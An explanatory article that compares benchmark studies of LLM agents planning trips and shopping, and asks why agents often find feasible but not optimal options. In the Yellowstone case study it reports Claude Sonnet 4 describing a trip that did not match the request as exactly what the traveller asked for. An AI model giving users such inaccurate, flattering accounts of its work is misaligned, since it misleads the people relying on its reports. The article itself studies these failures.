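A percentage can rank two agents only if both faced the same tasks under the same rules. Claude Opus 4.8 had an exact optimality rate of 38.6% in *AlgoWorlds* and GPT-5.2-pro scored 30.5% in *ConstraintBench*, but the two benchmarks set different problems. Claude also had to collect its information through tools and match the optimum exactly, while GPT-5.2-pro received each problem in full and was allowed a 0.1% margin. The eight-point difference therefore doesn't show which model is better at finding the best option.

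## What happens when a user asks a travel agent for the best trip?

The Death Valley hiker is one of 281 simulated travellers in *COMPASS*, which Qin and colleagues posted in October 2025 and revised with newer models in April 2026. Each traveller states what would make one trip better than another, such as a lower price, and the agent is instructed to find the best itinerary. Even so, in the revised results, leading models recommended a trip that met the traveller's requirements in 70 to 90% of tasks, but one of the best trips in only 20 to 60%.

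### From a hotel room to a whole trip

The tasks cover 20 US national parks. An agent has 18 tools for searching for flights, hotels and park permits, estimating driving times, doing arithmetic and keeping notes. It must also submit each package to a checking tool before recommending it. The tool rejects packages that don't exist in the database, so an agent cannot recommend an invented hotel.

The tasks have three levels of difficulty. In about half the tasks, the traveller needs only a hotel. Another 69 add flights, and the remaining 70 add both flights and a park permit or guided tour. Each level includes both kinds of objective, a single quantity and a wish list.

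In one of the flight tasks, a traveller from New York wants the cheapest four-day trip to Yosemite in August 2025, for no more than $1,500. The hotel must be within an hour and a half of the airport, and the traveller later asks for at least 2.5 stars and wifi on the plane. The agent has to find the cheapest among 1,800 feasible packages in the database. It costs $1,160.50 and includes a $310 flight to Fresno and three nights at Yosemite View Lodge, from 26 to 29 August.

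Each hotel or flight search covers one pair of dates. August has 28 four-day windows, so an agent would need at least 28 flight searches and 28 hotel searches to check them all, even if it considered only one airport and one town. It also has to match the hotel to the flight, because the choice of airport determines which hotels are close enough.

A guided tour fixes one date in the schedule. In the best package for the Arches task, the travellers fly out on 4 August, take a guided tour of the Fiery Furnace on 6 August and return the next morning. An agent that picks the cheapest flights first may find that no tour runs while the travellers are there.

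Every task has at least five hard constraints, and most have seven or eight. The simulated traveller may reveal some of them late. A program checks each trip the agent recommends against the constraints and gives the result to the traveller, who can complain and ask for another trip. Some travellers are instructed to be inattentive and may overlook a broken constraint.

This arrangement gives agents more help with constraints than with the objective. An agent that exceeds the budget may get several more attempts within the ten-turn limit, but one that recommends a feasible but overpriced trip doesn't, because the traveller doesn't complain. This uneven feedback probably explains some of the difference between the feasibility and optimality rates.

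### Weak models fail earlier than strong ones

The October 2025 results below show where different models went wrong. The first number in each pair is the percentage of tasks in which the agent recommended a feasible option, and the second is the percentage in which it recommended an option in the best 5%.

| Model | Hotel only | Hotel and flights | Hotel, flights and permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.5 / 68.3 | 89.9 / 52.2 | 74.3 / 31.4 |
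| Claude Opus 4 | 89.4 / 51.4 | 68.1 / 26.1 | 54.3 / 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.8 / 43.0 | 66.7 / 34.8 | 55.7 / 24.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 / 42.3 | 41.2 / 20.6 | 50.0 / 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.8 / 40.1 | 47.8 / 17.4 | 28.6 / 7.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 78.0 / 33.3 | 17.4 / 4.3 | 2.9 / 1.4 |

Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, found a feasible hotel about as often as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it also had to arrange flights, its feasibility rate fell from 78.0% to 17.4%, and with permits it almost never produced a feasible trip. The smaller Qwen3 models' rates also fell steeply. Qin and colleagues call this drop the plan-coordination gap.

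If each model had chosen a top-5% option whenever it found a feasible one, GPT-5's optimality rate on the flight tasks would have risen from 52.2% to 89.9%, while Qwen3 32B's would have risen only from 4.3% to 17.4%. Qwen3 32B had less to gain from better choices among feasible trips because it usually failed to find one that met the date, place and budget requirements.

The models differed in a similar way on tasks with many constraints. GPT-5 and the Claude models still met the requirements in most tasks with eight or more constraints, but most other models' success rates dropped sharply beyond seven.

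The models still took the objective into account. When GPT-5 recommended a feasible hotel, that hotel was in the top 5% about 71% of the time. Even Qwen3 32B's figure of 43% was far higher than random choice would give.

GPT-5's misses on the hotel tasks were also mostly near misses, at least by rank. In 88.0% of these tasks, it recommended a package in the top 20%. Its misses were larger when the trip included a permit. In about a quarter of the permit tasks, it recommended a trip that met every requirement but ranked outside the top 20%.

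Part of the drop in scores between levels may come from the scoring rules. Agents could recommend three packages at once on the hotel tasks but only one when flights were added, so GPT-5's drop from 68.3% to 52.2% may reflect the loss of two guesses as well as the harder planning.

Small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on the permit tasks by 27.1% to 24.3%, a difference of two tasks out of 70. Across Claude Sonnet 4's five runs of the full test, its top-5% rate ranged from 31.9% to 35.0%, and its feasibility rate from 66.1% to 68.8%. The top-20% rate was less stable, ranging from 47.4% to 55.0%. The scores were fairly repeatable across these runs, but a different set of parks and travellers could change them more.

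### Stopping the search too soon

The strongest models had tool-use error rates below 1%. Agents did better when they made more distinct searches and saw more offers, and Qin and colleagues conclude that the main problem was too little exploration.

They also sorted the tasks by how many searches an agent would need to be certain of finding the best option. A trip with fixed dates and a fixed location might need only one, while the hiker's flexible dates require at least 25. When GPT-5 recommended a feasible option, it was in the top 5% more than 80% of the time on tasks that needed one search, and around 60% of the time on tasks that needed more than five. The other models also did worse on tasks that needed more searches.

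A case study compares how two of the models searched. The traveller wanted the cheapest flight and hotel for a five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone in August, with a budget of $2,200, and asked the agent to explain its reasoning.

GPT-5 first looked up the nearby airports and checked which days of the week certain dates fell on. It searched for flights to more than one airport, then alternated between flights and hotels for dates in early, middle and late August. It explained that midweek trips are usually cheaper and that sampling the month would avoid having to try every date. Midweek trips were cheaper on average in this database.

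Claude Sonnet 4 searched for flights to only one airport, Cody, on two pairs of dates, 5 to 10 August and 12 to 17 August, and did not justify its choice of dates. It then looked for a hotel from 5 to 9 August. The nearest return flight left a day after checkout, so the traveller would have been away for six days instead of five, with nowhere to sleep on the last night. Claude's explanation still described the trip as exactly what the traveller had requested. It added that plenty of money would be left for meals and park fees, but that is true of many trips under $2,200 and does not show that this one was the cheapest.

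GPT-5's approach was better, but it didn't guarantee the cheapest option either. The hiker's cheapest stay, from Sunday 24 August to Saturday 30 August, happens to avoid a Saturday night, which is consistent with GPT-5's rule about weekends. That rule would reduce the 25 possible windows to four, but the agent would still have to search all four to find the cheapest. GPT-5 also restricted its Yellowstone hotel search to places with free cancellation and a minimum review score, neither of which the traveller had asked for. Either filter could have hidden the cheapest room.

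One example cannot show how the models usually search, and asking for an explanation may have changed what they did. The link between searching and success across the whole test is stronger evidence, but a more capable model may both search more and compare prices more carefully. If so, making a weaker model search more would help less than the link suggests.

Comparing the same model with and without the ability to write code is more direct. A short program can run a search for every possible date and sort the results, which would otherwise take dozens of separate tool calls. In the revised study, writing code raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's top-10% rate from 57% to 66%. That increase is much larger than the variation between Claude Sonnet 4's five runs, which all had top-10% rates between 39% and 42%.

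Using code removed about a fifth of the misses, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed to reach the top 10% in a third of the tasks. It is hard to tell why the code helped, because a program both searches more thoroughly than an agent making calls one at a time and makes fewer mistakes when adding up and ranking prices.

### Does the traveller's behaviour matter?

Agents scored lower when the simulated traveller disclosed the requirements slowly. If the Yosemite traveller mentions wifi only after the agent has chosen a flight, the agent may change its plan just enough to satisfy the new requirement instead of searching again. That can leave the traveller with a feasible but expensive trip.

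Asking the agent to double-check its recommendation did not help significantly. A likely reason is that an agent can confirm every price and date in its plan without running a new search. A more specific question, such as which dates it has not yet searched, might work better.

The final scores also don't measure how much work the traveller has to do. Qin and colleagues counted the extra turns each agent needed after the traveller revealed everything. GPT-5 needed the fewest. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed substantially more than GPT-4o, although the two finished with similar scores. Agents usually needed extra turns because they had recommended nothing or broken a constraint, so the traveller had to ask again. The traveller disclosed information at about the same points with every agent, which suggests that the agents themselves caused the difference.

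### How well the simulated travellers followed their instructions

A simulated traveller can spoil a test by changing the request, so an outside annotation service rated 198 traveller replies from 45 conversations. The replies averaged 3.9 out of 5 for clarity and 3.7 for how naturally they followed the conversation. In 4.0% of the replies the traveller failed to reveal a requirement when instructed to, and in 0.5% it wrongly objected to a recommendation.

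The more serious problem was that 6.1% of the replies, or about 12, contained invented facts. For example, a traveller might ask for a gym that isn't in its instructions. Up to 12 of the 45 conversations (27%) may have contained at least one such reply, depending on how many came from the same conversation.

An invented requirement could also make the feasible-optimal gap look larger than it is. If the hiker asks for a gym, an agent that complies will recommend a hotel with one. That hotel may still meet all the real constraints and count as feasible, but it is less likely to be the cheapest, so the agent could lose marks for doing what the hiker asked.

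This could explain some of the gap, but probably not the effect of longer searches. Simulated travellers have no obvious reason to invent more requirements when the dates are flexible, yet GPT-5 did much worse on those tasks.

The raters checked whether the simulated travellers followed their instructions and sounded natural, but not whether agents would succeed equally often with real people. *MIMESIS* (2026), a study of simulated users, measured that difference on τ-bench, the customer-service test, by comparing the same agent's success rates with simulated and human customers on tasks grouped by difficulty. The rates differed by an average of 18.8 percentage points when GPT-5.5 played the customer, and by 6.9 points when a smaller model trained to imitate users did.

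Those figures may not apply to *COMPASS*, where the simulated traveller has a narrower job and a program checks the constraints. But they are a good reason not to assume that a 60% optimality rate would hold for real customers, who also change their minds and give vague answers more often than simulated ones.

### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since April 2026, but no one seems to have published a retest on the same 281 tasks. Other travel tests give some idea of how newer models perform, though they measure different things.

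*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on trips that combine flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. GPT-5.6 did best, with a fully acceptable plan in 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, while the median agent managed 6.6%. GPT-5.6's rate is lower than GPT-5's feasibility rates in the table above, but *TREK* also requires the agent to infer needs from a short description such as "elderly travelers" or "with children", each of which corresponds to a fixed list of facilities.

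GPT-5.6 satisfied these unstated needs in 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but passed each of the other eight checks at least 86.7% of the time. Most of its failures therefore came from requirements that a *COMPASS* traveller would have mentioned. Qi and colleagues checked only whether a plan was acceptable, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.6 would have found the cheapest trip.

*LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to asking for the best plan. Its agents search maps and about 200,000 social-media posts and comments covering a small urban area. In one example, a driver wants to stop somewhere with short-legged dogs, see a popular lakeside sunset and spend as little time driving as possible. The agent must use the posts to work out which places fit, check when they are open and find the quickest order in which to visit them.

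Ten models passed an average of 89.4% of single lookups, 57.7% of tasks that combined several searches, and 40.2% of tasks that also required weighing costs and preferences to choose a final plan. GPT-5.4, the best model, passed 28.6% of the hardest trip-design tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 25.7%. The average share of necessary information that the agents' searches covered also fell from 96.5% to 64.6% as the tasks grew harder.

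Dong and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to incomplete searching, imprecise tool use and difficulty combining constraints. Incomplete searching was also the diagnosis for the national-park trips. The difficulty combining constraints suggests that some agents would choose badly even after a thorough search.

In June 2026 Chen and colleagues reported that the models in *Trip+* tended to produce itineraries that were technically possible but exhausting, even when the traveller's profile called for something gentler. Outside travel, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact optimum in only 38.2% of its runs on Xu and colleagues' problems. Newer models evidently still have difficulty, but these results don't show how much they have reduced it for a traveller who just wants the cheapest room.

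The national-park tasks use a frozen database, but on a live booking site the price may change or the last room may sell while the agent is still checking other dates. The agent may then have good reason to stop before it has searched all 25 windows, and the best policy depends on both how quickly rooms sell and what they cost.

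## Does the same gap appear in shopping and in planning for groups?

The gap in *COMPASS* might be specific to travel, where flexible dates multiply the number of searches. Online shopping has no dates to vary, so an agent looking for the cheapest phone only has to check its price in each shop and pick the lowest.

### The cheapest offer in four shops

For *WebMall*, Peeters, Steiner and colleagues (2025) built four simulated electronics shops and filled them with 4,421 real product offers. In 26 of the 91 tasks, the user wants the cheapest offer for a product, such as a Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus or a white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage. In another 23, the user wants every offer for a clearly specified product, such as a particular processor model. An answer succeeds only if it lists exactly the right offers.

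The first four rows below come from a 2026 version of the study. The other four come from *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025), in which GPT-5 attempted the same tasks with different ways of searching the shops.

| Model and method | All offers for a product | Cheapest offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, clicking through pages | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, clicking and keeping notes | 65% | 63% |
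| Qwen 3.6 Plus, clicking through pages | 52% | 54% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, clicking and keeping notes | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-5, clicking and keeping notes | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5, one search engine for all four shops | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5, a separate search tool for each shop | 87% | 69% |
| GPT-5, plain-language queries to each shop | 87% | 65% |

The cheapest-offer rate is lower in six of the eight rows, by 2 to 22 percentage points. With so few tasks, one answer changes a rate by about four points, so the small differences mean little.

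The two kinds of task also involve different products and different demands. An agent that overlooks one expensive offer fails a task that asks for every offer, but it can still find the cheapest. The agents usually did worse on the cheapest-offer tasks even though these are more forgiving in that respect, so comparing prices seems to add some difficulty.

Keeping notes raised GPT-5.4's rate on the cheapest-offer tasks and lowered it on the others. The agent may have been forgetting prices as it moved between shops, but the change amounts to only a few tasks. GPT-5.4 completed every task that only required adding a given product to the cart or checking out, so making the purchase was not the obstacle.

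Direct search tools helped GPT-5 list all the offers but did not help it find the cheapest. GPT-5 mini did improve on the cheapest-offer tasks, from 54% to 69% with the shared search engine.

Steiner and colleagues also examined the wrong answers of two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Sometimes the right offer never appeared in the search results, and sometimes the agent saw it and passed over it. Some of the wrong offers failed a requirement, while others met the requirements but cost too much. The success rates in the table don't distinguish between these errors or show how much a shopper would have overpaid.

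### Coupons for a whole basket

*ComboShoppingBench*, published in August 2026, has 291 tasks in which an agent fills a basket with items that work together, such as a phone and its accessories or the dishes for a group meal. The user states a budget, supplies five or six coupons and wants the agent to make the best use of them.

About 70% of the coupons belong to groups from which the user can redeem only one. Suppose a basket costs 150 yuan. One coupon takes 20 yuan off any basket over 120 yuan, and another takes off 15%, up to a maximum of 18 yuan. The first saves 2 yuan more, though without the cap the second would be better, because 15% of 150 is 22.50 yuan.

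GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning had the highest success rate of the 22 configurations tested, at 61.2%. Most of its failures had causes other than missed savings, since an agent must also meet every requirement for the goods, keep to the budget, explain the purchase clearly and report the prices correctly. It failed at least one requirement for the goods in 16.2% of tasks and did not keep to the budget in 13.7%.

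Separate scores for legal coupons and best coupons show how often an agent followed the coupon rules but could have saved more:

| Model | Extended reasoning | Legal coupons | Best coupons | Legal but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | On | 96.6% | 94.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 88.3% | 39.2% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 98.6% | 91.1% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 95.9% | 76.6% | 19.3% |
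| Qwen3.6-27B | On | 87.3% | 27.1% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Off | 95.2% | 64.3% | 30.9% |

Extended reasoning almost eliminated missed coupon savings for GPT-5.5 but increased them for Qwen3.6-27B. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B made more arithmetic errors and used its calculator an average of 1.2 times per task, compared with 4.2 times with reasoning off. Across all 11 models, the share of the legal coupon sets agents chose that were also the best rose from 68% to 83% with reasoning on. Agents usually missed savings by picking the worse of two competing coupons or by using neither.

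Agents also often spent too little. If a user wants to spend "around 300 yuan", the test accepts any total from 250 to 350, a range based partly on a survey of 35 people. Only 49% of answers fell within that range, and 36% fell below it. When the user stated a maximum instead, 85% of answers complied. Agents apparently often treat "around" as "no more than", although a user who names a rough figure may want the quality that amount buys.

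### Taking the first suitable offer

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopper whose agent has bought four skincare products and has $99.52 left. The shopper now wants a brightening gel cream, preferably the cheapest. GPT-5-mini opened the first of five options, a suitable cream for $19.99, and bought it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked at the others and bought one for $13.45.

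GPT-5-mini therefore paid $6.54 (almost 50%) more than necessary, although its instructions were to compare all the candidates. This is a clear example of satisficing, but we can't tell from a single purchase how often the model does this.

The MemoryArena test has 150 shopping tasks, each with six purchases in a fixed order. Each product has to be compatible with earlier ones, and the user wants the cheapest, the most expensive or the highest-rated of the compatible options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of the individual purchases right but completed only 12% of the tasks. GPT-5-mini got 58% of the purchases right and completed 1% of the tasks. A wrong purchase may be an incompatible product or a compatible one that wasn't the best, so these rates do not show how often the agents stopped too soon.

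In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent that makes offers. For example, an assistant looking for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking searches, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, receives proposals and pays for one.

Every model tested was severely biased towards the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The best models could approach the greatest possible overall benefit, but only under ideal search conditions, and results worsened sharply as the market grew.

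Unlike Simon's house seller, a diner loses little by waiting for a second proposal if the first stays open. If assistants rarely wait, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

The bias may depend on the model and the setting. In the *CAVEAT* marketplace, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol usually bought the best product unless the shop used sales tactics. But *CAVEAT* uses ranked product pages instead of competing proposals, so it isn't a replication of the Microsoft study.

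### When several people have to agree

Planning a group trip also requires deciding how much each person's preferences count. *GroupTravelBench*, from May 2026, has 650 tasks in which an agent joins a simulated group chat and plans a trip for two to six people. The trips last two to seven days and cover up to three Chinese cities.

Each traveller first mentions one to three preferences and generally reveals others only when the agent asks or makes a suggestion that violates a strong preference. In 77.4% of the tasks, at least two travellers have conflicting preferences. The agent can ask someone to compromise, or it can split the group for part of the day.

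Each traveller's score follows the two-to-one weighting of strong and weak preferences. The test then combines the scores in two ways:

group utility = (sum of the travellers' scores − penalties for splitting up) ÷ number of travellers

group fairness = 100 × (lowest traveller's score ÷ highest traveller's score)

Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Chen, have time for four sights. Ana and Ben insist on the same four museums, while Chen insists on four gardens. A plan earns two points for each of these wishes it meets and none for the rest.

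| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chen | Total | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four museums | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 5.33 | 0 |
| Three museums, one garden | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 4.67 | 33 |
| Two museums, two gardens | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4.00 | 100 |

The four museums give the highest total and the even split is the fairest, so the friends' preferences alone do not settle which plan is better. Adding up the scores lets Ana and Ben outvote Chen on every sight. Choosing the plan with the highest minimum score protects Chen, but it would also rule out a plan that gave Ana and Ben 20 points each and lowered Chen's score from 4 to 3.

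The friends could also separate, with Ana and Ben visiting the museums while Chen visits the gardens. Everyone would then score 8. Splitting once into two subgroups deducts one point from the total, so group utility would be 23 ÷ 3, or 7.67, with a fairness of 100. No plan in the table does better on these measures, but the friends may have booked the trip to spend time together. How much they mind separating is another preference, but the test uses a penalty fixed in advance.

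The fairness score can mislead too. A plan that gives everyone a single point scores 100. But if Ana lists five essential sights and Chen lists one, a plan that includes all six gives Ana 10 points and Chen 2, so its fairness is only 20, although both got everything they asked for.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest group utility of the nine models tested, at 10.47. It learned 64% of the travellers' preferences, while no other model learned more than 31%. GPT-5.1, which ran without extended reasoning, reached a group utility of 7.21 and made about a third as many tool calls as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A language-model judge still gave GPT-5.1 the second-highest score for how it handled the conversation, so an agent can seem helpful in the chat and still produce a mediocre plan.

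Fairness scores ranged only from 41.7 to 54.2. One version of Qwen3-4B, a very small model, scored 47.6, close to GPT-5.1's 48.1. This may mean that even capable models neglect some travellers, but a score that penalises differences in the number of wishes would also produce similar results across models.

### Why so few group plans are valid

The best validity rate was 12%, for Qwen3.5-Plus. DeepSeek-V4-Pro managed 8% and GPT-5.1 just 1%.

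A plan is valid only if it passes nine checks, so one error anywhere in the trip makes the whole plan invalid. It needs transport between cities, a hotel for every night and a way to get from each activity to the next. No one can be in two places at once, every attraction must be open, and every item must have a cost that matches the search results.

A long itinerary has many places for such an error. If a plan had 40 details and the agent got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 13% of its plans would be free of errors. Unlike the conversations in *COMPASS*, this one ends as soon as the agent submits a plan in the right format, so the agent also has little chance to correct a mistake.

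A plan is invalid if it omits either a taxi fare or a hotel, but only the missing hotel would leave the group with nowhere to sleep. The low rate therefore doesn't mean that nine out of ten trips would go badly wrong.

### Separating good choices from feasible ones

Of the results here, only the coupon scores in *ComboShoppingBench* isolate the choice among feasible options over many tasks, and they cover only the coupons, not the goods in the basket. The skincare purchase also isolates the choice, but it is one example. The first-proposal bias in *Magentic Marketplace* concerns the choice among offers too, but the overall benefit in that market also depends on which businesses the search finds.

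The success rates for *WebMall* and for the shopping tasks in MemoryArena don't separate poor choices from broken requirements. MemoryArena also has 270 group-travel tasks, and no model completed any of them. Each has only one valid solution, so these tasks test only whether an agent can find a feasible plan.

*GroupTravelBench* scores validity and utility separately, but its average utility includes invalid plans. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 10.47 is therefore an average over mostly invalid plans, which the group could not follow exactly as written. There are also too many possible itineraries for the designers to calculate the best one, so nobody knows how far 10.47 is from the optimum.

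Shopping agents do pass over better options, but the size of the gap varies greatly. It was smallest for GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, which had at most six coupons to choose from. Six coupons allow no more than 64 combinations, and the agent could see all the coupons from the start, whereas a traveller's agent has to find the options before it can compare them.

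## Do agents search too little, or misuse what they find?

An agent can overpay because it never found the cheapest trip, or because it had the information it needed but chose badly. Qin and colleagues mainly blamed too little searching for the poor national-park trips. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues reported almost the opposite from *AlgoWorlds*, where the strongest models usually collected enough information to work out the best answer but gave a worse one.

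### Recording what an agent found out

The test has 240 tasks, made from 120 problems in two formats each. The problems are of ten kinds, at four levels of difficulty. The agent gets the question and the rules but not the data, such as prices and capacities. It has to request the data through tool calls, each of which uses part of a fixed budget, and then submit a single answer.

When the dispatcher has to assign 14 jobs to five vehicles, for example, the agent has 97 units to use on lookups. Looking up a job takes 1 unit, looking up the cost of putting a vehicle into service takes 4, and looking up a vehicle's route prices takes 3. The agent can learn everything it needs with 51 units. It can't request everything, because the tools also offer the same data in many overlapping bundles, and requesting them all would take 401 units.

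Xu and colleagues generated the problems with a program, so they knew which facts were enough to reconstruct each one and determine its single optimum. They checked whether each agent's tool calls had returned a complete set of these facts. If an agent had a complete set and still missed the optimum, missing information was not the cause.

The agents could not run code or use a solver, so they did all the calculations in their own reasoning. Six of the seven models ran at their maximum reasoning effort. Some tasks offered one paid check of a proposed answer, which showed whether it was feasible and what it would cost, but not whether a better one existed.

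Each model attempted every task three times:

| Model | Feasible | Optimal | Had enough information | Optimal when it had enough | Share of misses with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 38.6% | 81.5% | 36.3% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 38.2% | 89.9% | 41.6% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.1% | 32.4% | 86.4% | 33.9% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.8% | 26.4% | 79.7% | 29.2% | 77% |
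| GLM 5.2 | 64.6% | 24.9% | 83.3% | 26.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9% | 16.1% | 79.6% | 17.8% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.9% | 5.4% | 37.9% | 3.3% | 39% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had enough information in 89.9% of its runs, but missed the optimum in 58.4% of those. Nearly all of these misses were feasible answers that cost too much or achieved too little.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had collected enough information in every run, and chosen as well as it did in the runs where it had enough, its optimality rate would have risen only from 38.2% to 41.6%, assuming the other runs were no harder. If it had collected no more information but always chosen correctly when it had enough, its rate would have been about 91%.

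Qwen 3.5 Plus was different, because it lacked a complete set of facts in most of the runs where it missed the optimum. This resembles the national-park results, where the weakest models often failed before they had any good options to compare.

An agent counts as having "enough" information only when it has a complete set of facts, though it can sometimes identify the best answer without one. Claude Opus 4.8 lacked a complete set in about 44 of every 240 runs and still found the best answer in 21 of those 44. An agent with a complete set may still miss or forget some of the facts in it. "Misuse" therefore includes forgetting a price, adding prices up wrongly and failing to consider a better combination.

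Many of the misses were also fairly small. When GPT-5.6 Sol gave a feasible but suboptimal answer, its median regret was about a fifth of the regret of the reference option, the option that scores zero.

### Why baskets were easy and transit routes were hard

GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 38.2% combines near-perfect results on some kinds of problem with almost complete failure on others:

| Problem | What the agent decides | Optimum found | Facts in a complete set |
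|---|---|---|---|
| Basket assembly | Which tickets to buy to cover every item exactly once | 100% | 262–640 |
| Station siting | Which of two sites to use in each zone | 98.6% | 284–326 |
| Fleet dispatch | Which vehicle does each job | 94.4% | 183–405 |
| Authorization planning | Which package to use at each stage | 72.2% | 2,633–7,781 |
| Sequential matching | Which partner to assign to each participant | 6.9% | 511–1,463 |
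| Migration portfolio | Which package to use for each group of components | 6.9% | 707–1,829 |
| Transit routing | Which leg to take at each stage | 1.4% | 1,755–6,963 |
| Machine layout | Which slot to put each machine in | 1.4% | 444–1,300 |
| Series portfolio | Which of two lots to take for each title | 0% | 381–1,458 |
| Evidence-joined routing | Which path to take through a network | 0% | 2,166–18,150 |

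GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved basket assembly perfectly. In transit routing, GPT-5.6 Sol found the optimum once in 72 runs and the other six models never did.

In basket assembly, each ticket covers either one item or three, and its price stays the same whatever else is in the basket. If a three-item ticket costs $10 and separate tickets for the same items cost $4 each, the agent can see that the three-item ticket saves $2. It still has to avoid covering an item twice, but it can make many useful comparisons without considering the whole basket.

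In transit routing, the cost of a leg depends on the one before it, because changing lines can be expensive. Each leg also has a code number, and the sum of the codes on the whole route must leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number. In a small invented example, the traveller takes leg A or B, then leg C or D, and the sum of the two codes must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

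| Route | Travel cost | Cost of changing lines | Total | Sum of codes | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 20 | 15 | 35 | 2 | Yes |
| A, then D | 23 | 15 | 38 | 5 | No |
| B, then C | 24 | 0 | 24 | 4 | No |
| B, then D | 27 | 0 | 27 | 7 | Yes |

The two cheapest legs are A and C, but the best allowed route is B and D. An agent that starts with A and C and changes one leg at a time will find only forbidden routes, so it might conclude that its first route is the best. It has to change both legs together to improve the route.

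GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar mistake in one of the real tasks. It had enough information but chose a route with less travel time and much higher transfer costs than the optimal route. The total was 63.3% higher than necessary.

The code numbers are artificial, but ordinary trips have rules that work the same way. If a traveller has exactly seven nights to divide among three towns, adding a night in one means removing one from another.

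These interactions probably explain part of the difference, but Xu and colleagues did not establish its cause. Authorization planning also has a remainder rule and costs that depend on consecutive choices, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.2% of those tasks. Those tasks may be easier because only certain packages can follow one another, which leaves fewer sequences to compare.

The number of facts a problem needs doesn't explain the pattern either. The three kinds of problem with the best results needed the fewest facts, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved series portfolio, even though it needed far fewer facts than authorization planning, which needed thousands.

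The difficulty for a conventional algorithm doesn't explain why agents did worse on transit routing either. The worst-case work for basket assembly grows exponentially with the number of items, while for transit routing it grows much more slowly. Xu and colleagues also matched the difficulty levels by the number of operations their algorithms needed, so the transit routing problems weren't simply bigger.

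Comparing the two formats helps test whether the agents had trouble reading the data. One format gives a route price in a single record, while the other splits it between two records that the agent has to connect. GPT-5.6 Sol found the optimum in 40.6% of runs with the simpler format and 35.8% with the other. Connecting the records made the tasks slightly harder, but the kind of problem had a much larger effect.

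### Do the two diagnoses conflict?

The results from *COMPASS* and *AlgoWorlds* can both be right because the tasks are difficult for different reasons. The Death Valley hiker's agent has more trouble finding the 51 feasible packages than choosing among them, because it has to work out for itself that it should check 25 sets of dates. Once it has all the packages, it only has to pick the lowest price. In the dispatcher's problem, the question names every job and vehicle, so the agent can easily tell what it still has to look up. But even when it has every price, it can still struggle to find the best combination.

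On trips that combine hotels, flights and permits, agents both search too little and misuse what they find. Qin and colleagues also describe poor reasoning about the offers found as a separate failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made more than 30 distinct searches, and when it did, it was less likely to find one of the best trips. Those tasks may have been harder, but the version that could write code exceeded 30 searches more often and still had a high success rate. This suggests that the ordinary version had trouble handling so many results.

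Their main measures are the number of searches an agent made and the number of offers it saw. Neither shows whether the best package was among those offers, so they can't separate the two types of miss as precisely as Xu and colleagues did.

Agents can also misuse information when they are choosing a single product. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol shopping requests with two equally important preferences, such as a light laptop and a long battery life, and varied only which came first. No run went past page 3 of 88, so the agent searched too little. But it also favoured whichever preference came first. Of the products it had inspected, it bought the one that best met the first preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the order reversed.

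Li and colleagues also found 23 runs in which an agent discovered the best product but rejected it because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged an important fact. Most often, the agent confused the list price with the price the user would pay. More searching would not have helped in these runs.

Researchers can't always separate the two failures. In another experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents opened that product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in every run and bought it in 48. They may have trusted a prominent product too much, or bought the first acceptable product they opened, as a satisficer would.

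Too little searching seems to have been the main problem in the largest of these shops. A prompt to search widely and check the choice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate only from zero to 13.3%. A tool that made the model justify, before buying, its claim to have searched enough and resolved any missing facts raised the rate to 66.7%. The model often searched more widely before using the tool, so the tool's availability alone seems to have changed when the model stopped searching.

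Agents also searched too little and misused what they found in *LifePlanner*'s map and social-media tasks. Invented facts were a smaller problem, since the agents mostly reported their findings accurately.

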